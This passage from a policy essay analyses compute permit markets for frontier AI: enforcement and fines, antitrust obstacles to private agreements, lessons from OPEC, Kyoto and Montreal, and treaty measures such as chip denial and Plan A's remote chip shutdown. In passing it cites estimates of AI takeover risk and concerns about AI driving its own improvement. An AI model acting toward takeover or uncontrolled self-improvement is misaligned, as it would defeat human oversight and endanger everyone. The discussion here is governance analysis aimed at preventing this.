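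RECLAIM's fee would be hard to copy for compute. The smog regulator could spend the money on reducing smog from other sources, such as cars and trucks, but a compute regulator would have to offset the extra compute by paying someone outside the cap to switch off chips, and then check that they stayed off.

### Why repayment may not be enough

A power plant can largely make up for extra pollution by emitting less the next year, but a training run leaves a model behind. A developer with 2 million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 15 days. With annual settlement, the regulator might not learn of the run until a year later. Deducting the roughly 700 million GPU-hours from the developer's future permits would restrict its later work, but the developer would still have the model. If the model was good at AI research, it could help the developer get more out of its remaining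 permits.

The compliance condition also assumes that a developer can buy the permits it wants. In AI, rivals might refuse to sell, or a holding limit might stop the purchase. In the earlier example, a breakthrough made every unit worth 60 more to A alone. With a limit of 60 permits, A's next unit was worth 100 to it, while the market price was 40. With a 10% chance of detection, a fine of 400 would no longer deter A. The regulator would need a fine of 1,000 and would have to guess that figure without knowing about the breakthrough.

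The fine needed to deter a developer can also be more than the developer can pay. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets wants to use 700 million GPU-hours without permits, which cost $1 per GPU-hour. If the chance of detection is 10%, the fine has to be at least $7 billion to deter it. But the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million, and it saves $700 million. No fine can deter it unless the chance of detection is at least 35%. A richer developer could pay the fine, but it might still take the risk if it expected a lead in AI to be worth more than everything it owned.

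Christoph's proposal for penalties that start low and rise with each offence is fair to companies that make honest mistakes, but it suits this problem badly because a developer may need only one overrun to get ahead of its competitors. The regulator could instead base the penalty on the size of the overrun, so that a small accounting error would bring a small penalty and an unpermitted training run would bring a large one, even for a first offence.

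### Remedies that act earlier or reach further

The regulator could require developers to hold permits before they use compute. A cloud provider would check a customer's permit balance and refuse to start a large job that the balance didn't cover. This is the only remedy discussed here that could prevent the model from being trained. It would work less well for developers that own their chips, since they would be checking their own balances. For them, the regulator could settle accounts every two weeks instead of every year, though even that might be too slow to stop a 15-day run.

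Deposits make fines easier to collect because a developer's owners can't withdraw the money before a fine falls due. However, a deposit doesn't increase the amount a developer can pay. Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that developers would get back with interest if a model caused no safety problems within a set time. A compute regulator could instead return the deposit once an auditor had confirmed the developer's compute use. The developer in the example would have to deposit all $2 billion even if the chance of detection were 35%. At a 10% cost of capital, that would cost it $200 million a year if the deposit earned no interest, so large deposits would favour established companies over newcomers.

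Suspending chip deliveries would hurt even a developer that could easily afford a fine. If the developer normally doubles its chips every year, six months without deliveries would leave it with 29% fewer than it had planned. The regulator could enforce the suspension through a handful of chip suppliers, but it would also have to stop the developer from renting replacements. The developer would keep its existing chips and the model it had trained, so the suspension would reduce its lead gradually.

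Revoking a developer's licence to operate would be much harsher, so the regulator might never do it. The Alamitos plant was back in service within about a month because people needed its electricity. A more believable threat would be to suspend the developer's permits for capabilities R&D while letting it keep serving customers. That requires separate permits or records for the two uses, which are hard to tell apart.

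Limits on the resulting model come closest to taking away what the developer gained. The regulator could ban the developer from selling the model or using it for research until it had handed over the permits it owed, or order it to delete the model. There is precedent for deletion in a 2021 case, when the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company that had misled users about face recognition, to delete algorithms it had developed with their photos. Deletion would be less complete for a frontier model, because the developer might already have used it to train other models, and its researchers would remember what they had learned. Someone would also have to verify that no copies remained. A ban on using the model would require continuing checks on the developer's chips, but unlike a fine, it would work even if the company had no money.

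Holding executives personally liable also allows penalties beyond the company's assets. Stranlund and Dhanda list criminal cases against executives as one way to enforce a permit market. Under a US law passed in 2002, a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years. A similar rule for compute reports could deter an executive who was willing to risk the company's money. It would work best against hidden data centres and false chip counts. Prosecutors would find it much harder to prove that an executive had lied by classifying a doubtful project as safety research.

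## Could developers run a quota market themselves, or would governments have to?

AI developers could try to run a quota market by contract, but they would struggle to enforce it, and it would probably be illegal in the United States and Europe. Only governments can impose the harsher penalties for exceeding a quota, such as suspending a licence or sending an executive to prison. Governments could set up the market through a national law or a treaty.

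| | Private agreement | National law | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the cap | The developers, by negotiation | The legislature, or a regulator it authorises | The member governments |
| Who can punish | Other members, by keeping a deposit or ending the deal | Regulators and courts, with fines, suspensions and prison | Each government punishes its own developers, and other governments can retaliate against it |
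| Whom it binds | Developers that sign, until they leave | Every developer in the country | Countries that join, which must then pass their own laws |

### Would developers keep a private agreement?

Companies have run a private cap-and-trade market before. The Chicago Climate Exchange opened in 2003, and members such as Ford and DuPont signed contracts to cut their greenhouse gas emissions in steps, reaching 6% by 2010, or to buy permits from members that had cut more. Developers could probably run a similar market for compute. But any company that expected the cuts to be expensive could stay out of the exchange. The price of a permit also fell from more than $7 a tonne in 2008 to about 10 cents in 2010, when hopes of a federal carbon law had faded and trading ended.

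Members of a compute agreement would have to give up more. Ford could reduce its emissions and sell as many cars as before, while a developer that gives up compute does less research or serves fewer customers.

In the three-lab market with a cap of 120, any lab that goes back to its old level of compute uses 40 extra units and gains 800. Suppose each extra unit that any lab uses raises the risk of a serious accident enough to cost every lab 10. A lab that breaks the agreement then loses 400 from its own extra units, so it comes out 400 ahead whatever the others do. But if all three break it, the 120 extra units cost each lab 1,200, and each ends up 400 worse off than if all had kept to it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used for the real labs in July.

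The labs could solve this by each depositing more than 400 with a neutral company, which would keep the deposit of any lab it caught breaking the agreement. That requires reliable audits and a contract that courts will enforce.

### What happened to OPEC's quotas

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has set production quotas for its members since 1982, with no court to enforce them. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that members exceeded their quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. He concluded that OPEC sets easy targets and misses even those. The quotas may still have had some effect, since members might have produced even more without them, but this is a poor record for a system that relies on promises.

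OPEC cannot fine its members. Discipline has come mainly from Saudi Arabia, its largest producer. In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia cut its own output by more than two-thirds while other members exceeded their quotas. It then gave up and raised production, and in 1986 the oil price fell by more than half. The economists James Griffin and William Neilson concluded in 1994 that Saudi Arabia afterwards tolerated a small amount of cheating but punished larger amounts.

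Since 2020, OPEC and its allies have required countries that exceed their quotas to make up for it with extra cuts. Kazakhstan, an ally that already owed such cuts, kept exceeding its quota for most of 2025. Members can also leave, as Angola did after a dispute over its quota in 2023.

Five or six AI developers might watch one another more closely than a dozen oil states do, but they would find it harder to detect and punish cheating. Analysts can estimate a country's oil exports by tracking tankers, but nobody outside a data centre can see how its owner divides the compute. Saudi Arabia could punish cheats by flooding the market, because extra oil lowers the price everyone receives. A developer that retaliated in kind would use more compute, which the agreement was supposed to prevent.

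### Why competition law gets in the way

OPEC has survived in US courts because its members are governments, a protection AI companies don't have. In 1981 an appeals court refused to hear a trade union's case against OPEC because that would have meant judging the official acts of foreign states.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering justifications, a standard called *per se* illegality. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause in AI development could fall under this standard, because competitors would be agreeing to stop making and releasing products. A compute quota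 is milder than a pause, but it would also be an agreement between competitors to limit their activity.

Developers might not be able to defend a quota market on safety grounds, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls on people who never bought the product. Developers would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

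The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit. Felstead looks at a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal pact but still works like a joint restraint. A formal pact carries the most risk, because the notifications, inspections and penalties used to enforce it would also be proof in court that it existed.

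Trading would probably make matters worse. In the three-lab market, A pays C 800 and C cuts its compute from 40 units to 20. That is an ordinary permit sale under a national law, but under a private agreement it is a company paying its competitor to do less.

The EU's Court of Justice has already ruled on a similar agreement. In 2002, ten large Irish beef processors agreed to cut the industry's capacity by 25%, with the companies that stayed in business paying those that closed. The court held in 2008 that the plan's purpose was anticompetitive, even though the processors said they were responding to a crisis of overcapacity. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements that limit production, investment or technical development, and a compute quota could limit all three. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning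 diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Article 101 also makes prohibited agreements void, so a developer that lost its deposit for cheating could sue to get it back.

### Which exemptions exist?

Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave real competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let washing-machine makers stop producing their least efficient models, mainly because households would save on electricity. A compute quota would be harder to justify because its benefit is a lower chance of disaster, which can't be measured as a saving on consumers' bills.

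Developers could not ask the EU to approve their agreement in advance, either. The EU stopped granting individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, and its only informal safe harbour for standards that competitors write together covers sustainability. Developers would have to judge for themselves whether their agreement was legal, and would risk a fine of up to 10% of their worldwide revenue if they were wrong.

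American antitrust exemptions mostly require a government to order or sponsor the cooperation. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted raisin sales to raise prices, because the state had ordered it. The Defense Production Act has given companies a defence when they cooperate under a federally sponsored agreement. Medical suppliers used it during the Covid pandemic, though they were trying to increase supply. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that limits them all, so AI developers can lawfully ask Congress for a cap that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves.

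### The waiver Amodei asked for

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan for slowing AI on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

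Amodei acknowledges that parts of the second step are legally difficult and need government support. He asked Washington either to mediate or to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety talks (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). With a waiver, governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them.

That waiver would not be enough for a quota market, because it would let developers discuss safety but not limit compute, punish members that exceed their share, or pay a competitor for its permits. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July appears even narrower. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes it as an antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about threats.

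Even the narrow request met resistance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's appeal for an exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objects to an industry policing itself and notes that Anthropic, which wants to slow the race, is winning it.

Within a week, on September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's public response as an acceptance, and their complaint includes no leaked documents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company would not wait for an exemption, and a colleague confirmed that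 it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They still have to prove that these statements amount to an agreement, but the case shows how little coordination can lead to a claim for triple damages.

### What a law or a treaty would add

A statute would remove most of the competition-law problem, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Developers would still break competition law if they rigged a permit auction, but not by complying with the cap itself.

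In the United States, Congress would probably have to pass a law to create the market. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a climate plan that would have let states use permit trading to shift electricity generation away from coal. It held that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clearer authority for such a large change. An agency that created compute permits under a general safety or trade law could expect the same challenge.

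A treaty can reach more developers, but there is no police force to enforce it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave richer countries tradeable quotas for greenhouse gases. A country that exceeded its quota had to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period, and could not sell permits in the meantime. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving, which spared it the penalty. Similar rules work well for power plants, which cannot withdraw from their country's laws.

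Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with national rules and extending them to other countries later. That way, a government would have working auditors and permit accounts before it had to persuade a rival to trust them.

### Where matters stood in early December 2026

No statement, company commitment or bill described below provides for compute quotas or permit trading.

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calls for an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI down, but leaves the method open. It had 1,134 signatories, including Amodei, at its launch in July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter.

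On September 29 the White House announced a voluntary accord with six AI companies covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. Officials were considering whether to give the accord legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*), but it covers how companies supervise their work, not how much compute they use.

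On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five parts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland and colleagues suggest waiting perhaps nine months.

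Anthropic chose these delays on its own, so they carry little antitrust risk, but they also do little to slow the industry. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's perplexity scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes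 a model capable and is easy to game.

Developers couldn't trade allowances under a limit on model ability, because one developer reaching the limit doesn't stop the others from reaching it too. Under a compute cap, each GPU-hour is available to only one developer. Compute permits also avoid disputes over how to score a model, but they track what the model can do less closely. If the companies adopted OpenAI's limits by private agreement, they would face the same competition law as with a quota.

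Congress had three major AI proposals before it, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main feature | Nearest thing to a quota |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | None |
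| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm to others | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

A regulator might try to carry out the SAFE AI Act's growth limits by capping compute, but it would need clear authority to issue and sell permits. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, a year and a half later than the 15% limit in Larsen and Dean's plan.

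### The case against a national quota, and the replies

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that a regulator would handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same limits (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. That is probably true of developers that rely on copying, but Chinese developers could still do their own research, so a strict national cap would shrink the American lead.

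Whether regulation is worth losing part of the lead depends on how likely an AI takeover is without it. Lifland and colleagues give an illustration in which full-speed AI development has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible takeover, and American regulation reduces this to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. At those odds, giving up part of the lead is an easy choice. Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 1% would see a large sacrifice for a small gain. An international deal would ease this trade-off, but President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety in early October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), even though the two countries had taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

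Sacks also predicts long queues of models waiting for approval. That objection applies better to the MONITOR Act than to a quota, because a developer with enough permits could start training without asking anyone, and one without enough could buy more the same day. But the government would first have to choose a unit, rate every type of chip and find auditors, then keep all of this up to date. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. Lifland and colleagues are more hopeful and think the government could, with almost no preparation, require companies to slow down. But they have simple rules in mind, such as making companies use all their compute to serve customers for a while, and a permit market would take longer to set up.

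Regulatory capture is the hardest objection to answer. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that safety rules protect the leading companies from competitors, just as drug makers would be protected if they designed the approval process for generic versions of their own drugs. In a post archived by The Code, a reply from Anthropic's side points out that California's SB 53 exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and that Anthropic wants pacing to slow only the best models while others catch up.

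Exempting small companies protects them from the cost of the rules, but it doesn't prevent lobbying over permits. A developer that receives valuable permits free has a reason to lobby to keep them, as owners of fishing quotas do. It also wants the regulator to issue fewer permits to everyone else if it plans to sell its own, or to loosen the cap if it needs more. Annual auctions would reduce this pressure because no developer would hold an asset that it could lose in the next reform, but developers would still have a reason to push for a looser cap.

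The design also affects how easily companies and politicians can abuse the rules. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to press risk assessors for favourable ratings, and worry that a government could use the ratings to punish a company it disliked. They consider a uniform compute rule safer because it treats every company alike. By that reasoning, Christoph's risk multiplier and Bornstein and Bedi's adjustable "assistance factor" are weak points, because each lets an official decide how many permits a particular developer needs or gets.

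Companies can also influence a law before it passes. Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, and Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it was not clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would have overridden. Amodei's November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

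Congress created the sulphur market in 1990 with large majorities from both parties, in a law that gave power companies nearly all the permits for free. A 2009 carbon bill would also have given away most of its permits at first. It passed the House by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it.

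## What can be done about developers and countries that stay outside?

Developers beyond the reach of a quota law or treaty can still use as much compute as they like. If the scheme makes AI safer, they benefit without giving anything up, which economists call free-riding. They may also gain business, because some of the work that a cap prevents in one country can move to another, an effect known as leakage.

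### How a permit price sends work abroad

Suppose labs A and B are in a country that adopts a cap, and lab C is in a country without one. Before the cap, the three labs use 240 units of compute. The government then issues 100 permits in total to A and B, and the permit price settles at 40. C still uses 60 units, so total use falls to 160.

A and B can avoid the permits by running jobs in C's country. If moving a job costs an extra 15 a unit, for slower connections, foreign lawyers and tighter security, neither lab will pay more than 15 for a permit. At that price they want 150 units in total, so they use their 100 permits at home and run the other 50 units abroad.

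| | A and B at home | A and B abroad | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 180 | 0 | 60 | 240 |
| Cap of 100, and jobs can't move | 100 | 0 | 60 | 160 |
| Cap of 100, and jobs can move | 100 | 50 | 60 | 210 |
| Cap of 80, and jobs can move | 80 | 70 | 60 | 210 |

Leakage offsets 50 of the 80 units that A and B were supposed to give up. Cutting the cap to 80 doesn't reduce the total any further, because another unit of work moves abroad for every permit the government withdraws. The price stays at 15 however tight the cap is.

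In 2014 the economists Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed studies of carbon policies and found typical leakage estimates of 5% to 25%, well below the 62.5% in this example. But a cement company has to build a new plant to move its emissions, while an AI developer can send a job abroad over the internet if someone there has spare chips.

The government can close the easiest route by requiring its own developers to hold permits for the compute they use anywhere in the world. A developer could then escape the cap only by moving its headquarters. But the rule wouldn't stop C from hiring A's researchers, or from buying chips more cheaply because the cap had reduced demand.

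Leakage can also run the other way. USCC's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a report by a commission that advises the US Congress, points out that cloud services could let China use advanced chips in other countries. Knowledge is an exception because, as Lifland and colleagues argue, outsiders have less to copy when the leading developers slow down.

### Barrett's test for a treaty

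Nobody can force a country to sign a treaty or keep to it, so the economist Scott Barrett asks whether a treaty enforces itself. A treaty does so if each country is better off joining than staying out, given what the others do, and each member is better off complying than cheating. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett found that self-enforcing treaties often achieve little, because either few countries join or the members promise little more than they would have done anyway.

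A simple version of Barrett's model shows why. It has ten identical countries. Each unit of compute that one of them gives up adds safety worth 1 to every country. A country that gives up q units loses q²/2. Acting alone, a country gives up one unit, because it would lose more than it gained by giving up a second. Treaty members also count the benefit to each other, so in a treaty with k members, each gives up k units.

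| Members | Each member gives up | Total given up by all ten countries | A member's net gain | Its net gain if it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Each of the ten countries would gain 9.5 with no treaty and far more if all ten joined. But any one of them would do even better by leaving while the other nine make the cuts, so countries keep leaving until three remain. Three would also remain if there were a hundred countries.

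An AI treaty would need fewer members than a climate treaty, because a few countries hold most of the world's compute. Forethought gives the shares before the deal in Plan A as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else, so two or three members could cover nearly all of it. A climate treaty that covers 90% of emissions can prevent most of the damage, but under an AI treaty, one outsider with enough chips could still train the dangerous model that everyone else had agreed not to train.

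*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives rough estimates of how quickly outsiders could catch up. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without restraining anyone else, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

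### What Kyoto lacked and Montreal had

The economists Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol had met their targets for 2008 to 2012. Nine of them emitted more than their quotas and made up the difference with permits or credits from elsewhere.

The Kyoto Protocol's problem was participation. The United States never ratified it, and Canada left. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2010 they were about 17% above that level, and its government said that buying enough permits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. A country could leave without penalty by giving a year's notice, and Canada's exit took effect about two weeks before the first commitment period ended. Even a country that stayed could avoid the penalty for missing its target, a deduction from its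 next quota, by negotiating a larger quota or not accepting one at all.

Permit trading gave at least one country a reason to join the Kyoto Protocol. Russia's quota equalled its 1990 emissions, but its industry had since collapsed, so it had a huge surplus to sell. Attracting members with surplus permits has a serious drawback, because every one that a buyer uses allows emissions that would not otherwise have happened.

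The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying outside. Members stopped buying these chemicals from non-members and later stopped selling to them. They also banned imports of non-members' products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Poorer countries got about ten extra years to comply, and from the early 1990s a fund paid for their switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

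The Montreal Protocol also allowed a form of quota trading. A member could transfer part of its production allowance to another, as long as their combined total did not rise. This let manufacturers close small plants and concentrate production in efficient ones.

Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol's success. Outsiders often don't believe threats of sanctions that would also hurt the countries imposing them. Members of the protocol had a reason to carry out their threat, because restricting trade also kept production from moving to non-members. They hardly needed to, since nearly every country joined. A compute treaty would be harder to make work, though, because chemical companies had substitutes to sell, while a developer short of compute has nothing comparable to switch to.

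### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader trade penalty. Club members would agree on a minimum carbon price, which each could reach through a tax or permits. They would charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the emissions from making the goods. Nordhaus found that duties based only on those emissions would be too small to persuade many countries to join.

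Nordhaus then modelled 15 regions, each deciding whether to join a club. Without a tariff, no club survived. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff was not enough to sustain a large club.

The ten-country example has the same pattern. If the other members keep their cuts when one country leaves, that country gains 8 when the cut is 5 units each and 40.5 when it is 10. Doubling the cut therefore makes the necessary penalty about five times as large. A treaty that slightly slowed the growth of compute might survive with mild penalties, while one that halved compute would need very harsh ones.

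The model assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, which is doubtful for AI. During its 2025 trade dispute with the United States, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. A tariff on AI services alone would provoke less retaliation, but it would also put less pressure on outsiders, because a country that wanted AI mainly for its army or its own companies would have few AI exports to tax.

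### Why chips make exclusion possible

Members of a compute treaty could impose a stronger penalty than a tariff by refusing to sell outsiders the chips they need. Most AI chips come from one family of manufacturing processes that probably only two or three plants can run, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together cut off almost any country's supply.

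China would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state, but no chip agreement can work without Taiwan. The draft treaty suggests copying an arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the nuclear treaty, but it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the inspection agency.

Several things would weaken the penalty over time:

- **Domestic chipmaking.** Chinese factories already make AI chips, and cutting China off completely would increase its reasons to build more.
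- **Smuggling.** The researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If each matched an H100, 140,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven months.
- **Existing stocks.** Refusing to sell new chips does not switch off old ones. AI chips typically stay in use for a few years, so an outsider that had stockpiled them would feel the penalty only gradually.
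- **Better algorithms.** The draft treaty cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After three years, an outsider would need only a twenty-seventh of the original amount.

The draft treaty tries to slow all four. It would ban much research on better algorithms, track each new chip from the factory, and let the United States and China limit how many chips the world makes. Every sale of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need approval from both countries. The rules for equipment are stricter than those for chips because equipment lasts longer, and a country could otherwise join, build up a chip industry with other members' help, and then leave.

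### What the proposals would do to outsiders

The main proposals for international enforcement mostly restrict access to compute, and some escalate to sanctions and force. None relies on a tariff like Nordhaus's. All except Plan A would enforce ceilings on training runs rather than tradeable quotas, but a quota treaty could use most of the same measures.

Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use. Members could also ban these rentals and stop non-members from using their AI models. One advantage of allowing rentals under a quota scheme is that the cap would cover them, since cloud providers in member countries would need permits for foreign customers' jobs. A complete ban would give non-members a stronger reason to build data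 centres that nobody monitors.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding limits on chip production, checks on customers, and powers to seize illegal chips. It also suggests building controls into chips. One such control, offline licensing, makes a chip stop working unless its owner keeps obtaining new licences. A country that left the treaty would then lose the use of chips it already had, which would remove much of the advantage of stockpiling. Offline licensing would not affect the millions of chips made without it.

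*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a milder plan, proposed by Robert Trager and colleagues, for an international body that would certify countries whose rules met its standards. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries, an approach borrowed from the Montreal Protocol. Cloud providers could also refuse to serve developers that had no licence to train large models. The paper also cites research suggesting that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and have ways to enforce their rules.

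If denying chips failed, the draft treaty provides for economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or attack its data centres. These powers would apply to outsiders that had never agreed to the treaty. An outsider might treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war, so the threat would be much more believable against a small country than against Russia or China, which have nuclear weapons.

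In a permit market, these measures would also need to be proportionate to the violation. Bombing a data centre would be an absurd response to a country exceeding its quota by 5%. But if the only lesser penalty were a deduction from the next quota, as under Kyoto, countries could exceed their quotas by moderate amounts with little consequence.

### What could outsiders be offered?

Penalties and rewards can partly substitute for each other. Suppose lab C's country can join A and B under a shared cap of 120, with a permit price of 40. As a member, C would use 20 units, worth 1,000 to it, and sell any leftover permits. If it stays outside, it pays for no permits but is limited to the compute it can obtain.

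| Compute C can get outside | Value to C | Free permits it needs before joining pays |
|---|---|---|
| 60 units (no chip denial) | 1,800 | 40 |
| 45 units | 1,688 | 38 |
| 30 units | 1,350 | 29 |
| 15 units | 788 | 15 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If C can buy all the chips it wants, A and B have to offer it a third of the cap. If denying C chips holds it to 15 units, they can offer 15 permits and keep the other 25, which are worth 1,000. As C's own chip industry grows, A and B have to offer more. A treaty that satisfied everyone at signing could therefore fail Barrett's test a few years later unless members adjusted the quotas.

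These extra permits come out of a fixed cap, so unlike Russia's surplus, they don't raise total use. But they require A and B to pay a rival, so the offer seems better suited to countries such as India or the Gulf states, which want data centres and are less threatening competitors than China.

Access to chips is itself a reward in the draft treaty, since only members could buy and run them, subject to inspection. The draft also mentions help with security. Scholefield and colleagues list other possible benefits, including a joint international laboratory and shared AI technology for countries that could not develop it themselves. A fund like the Montreal Protocol's could pay for data centres, inspectors and permit accounts in poorer countries.

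Rewards encourage developers and countries to join only if outsiders can't get them. Plan A would publish AI research so that dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders, but outsiders could read it as easily as members. Outsiders would also benefit from safer AI without joining. Chips, cloud accounts and permits are better incentives because members can withhold them from outsiders.

### Plan A's mutual compute destruction

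The United States and China are too powerful for anyone to exclude easily, so AI Futures Project's *Plan A* has each threaten the other's compute. After the deal, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy its own data centres as it withdrew so that the other couldn't take them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, defends these locations, arguing that putting the data centres farther from the rival would make a war over them more likely.

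The chips would also depend on regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country. China could disable American chips by stopping the messages, and the United States could do the same to Chinese chips. Each side would keep a smaller stock of older compute in storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal, so both could return to roughly their original positions.

The plan needs such a drastic threat because it lets compute keep growing while restraining AI software. Forethought cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. After a hundredfold increase, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If the deal broke down and there were no way to get rid of the extra compute, the world could be in more danger than if the deal had never been made.

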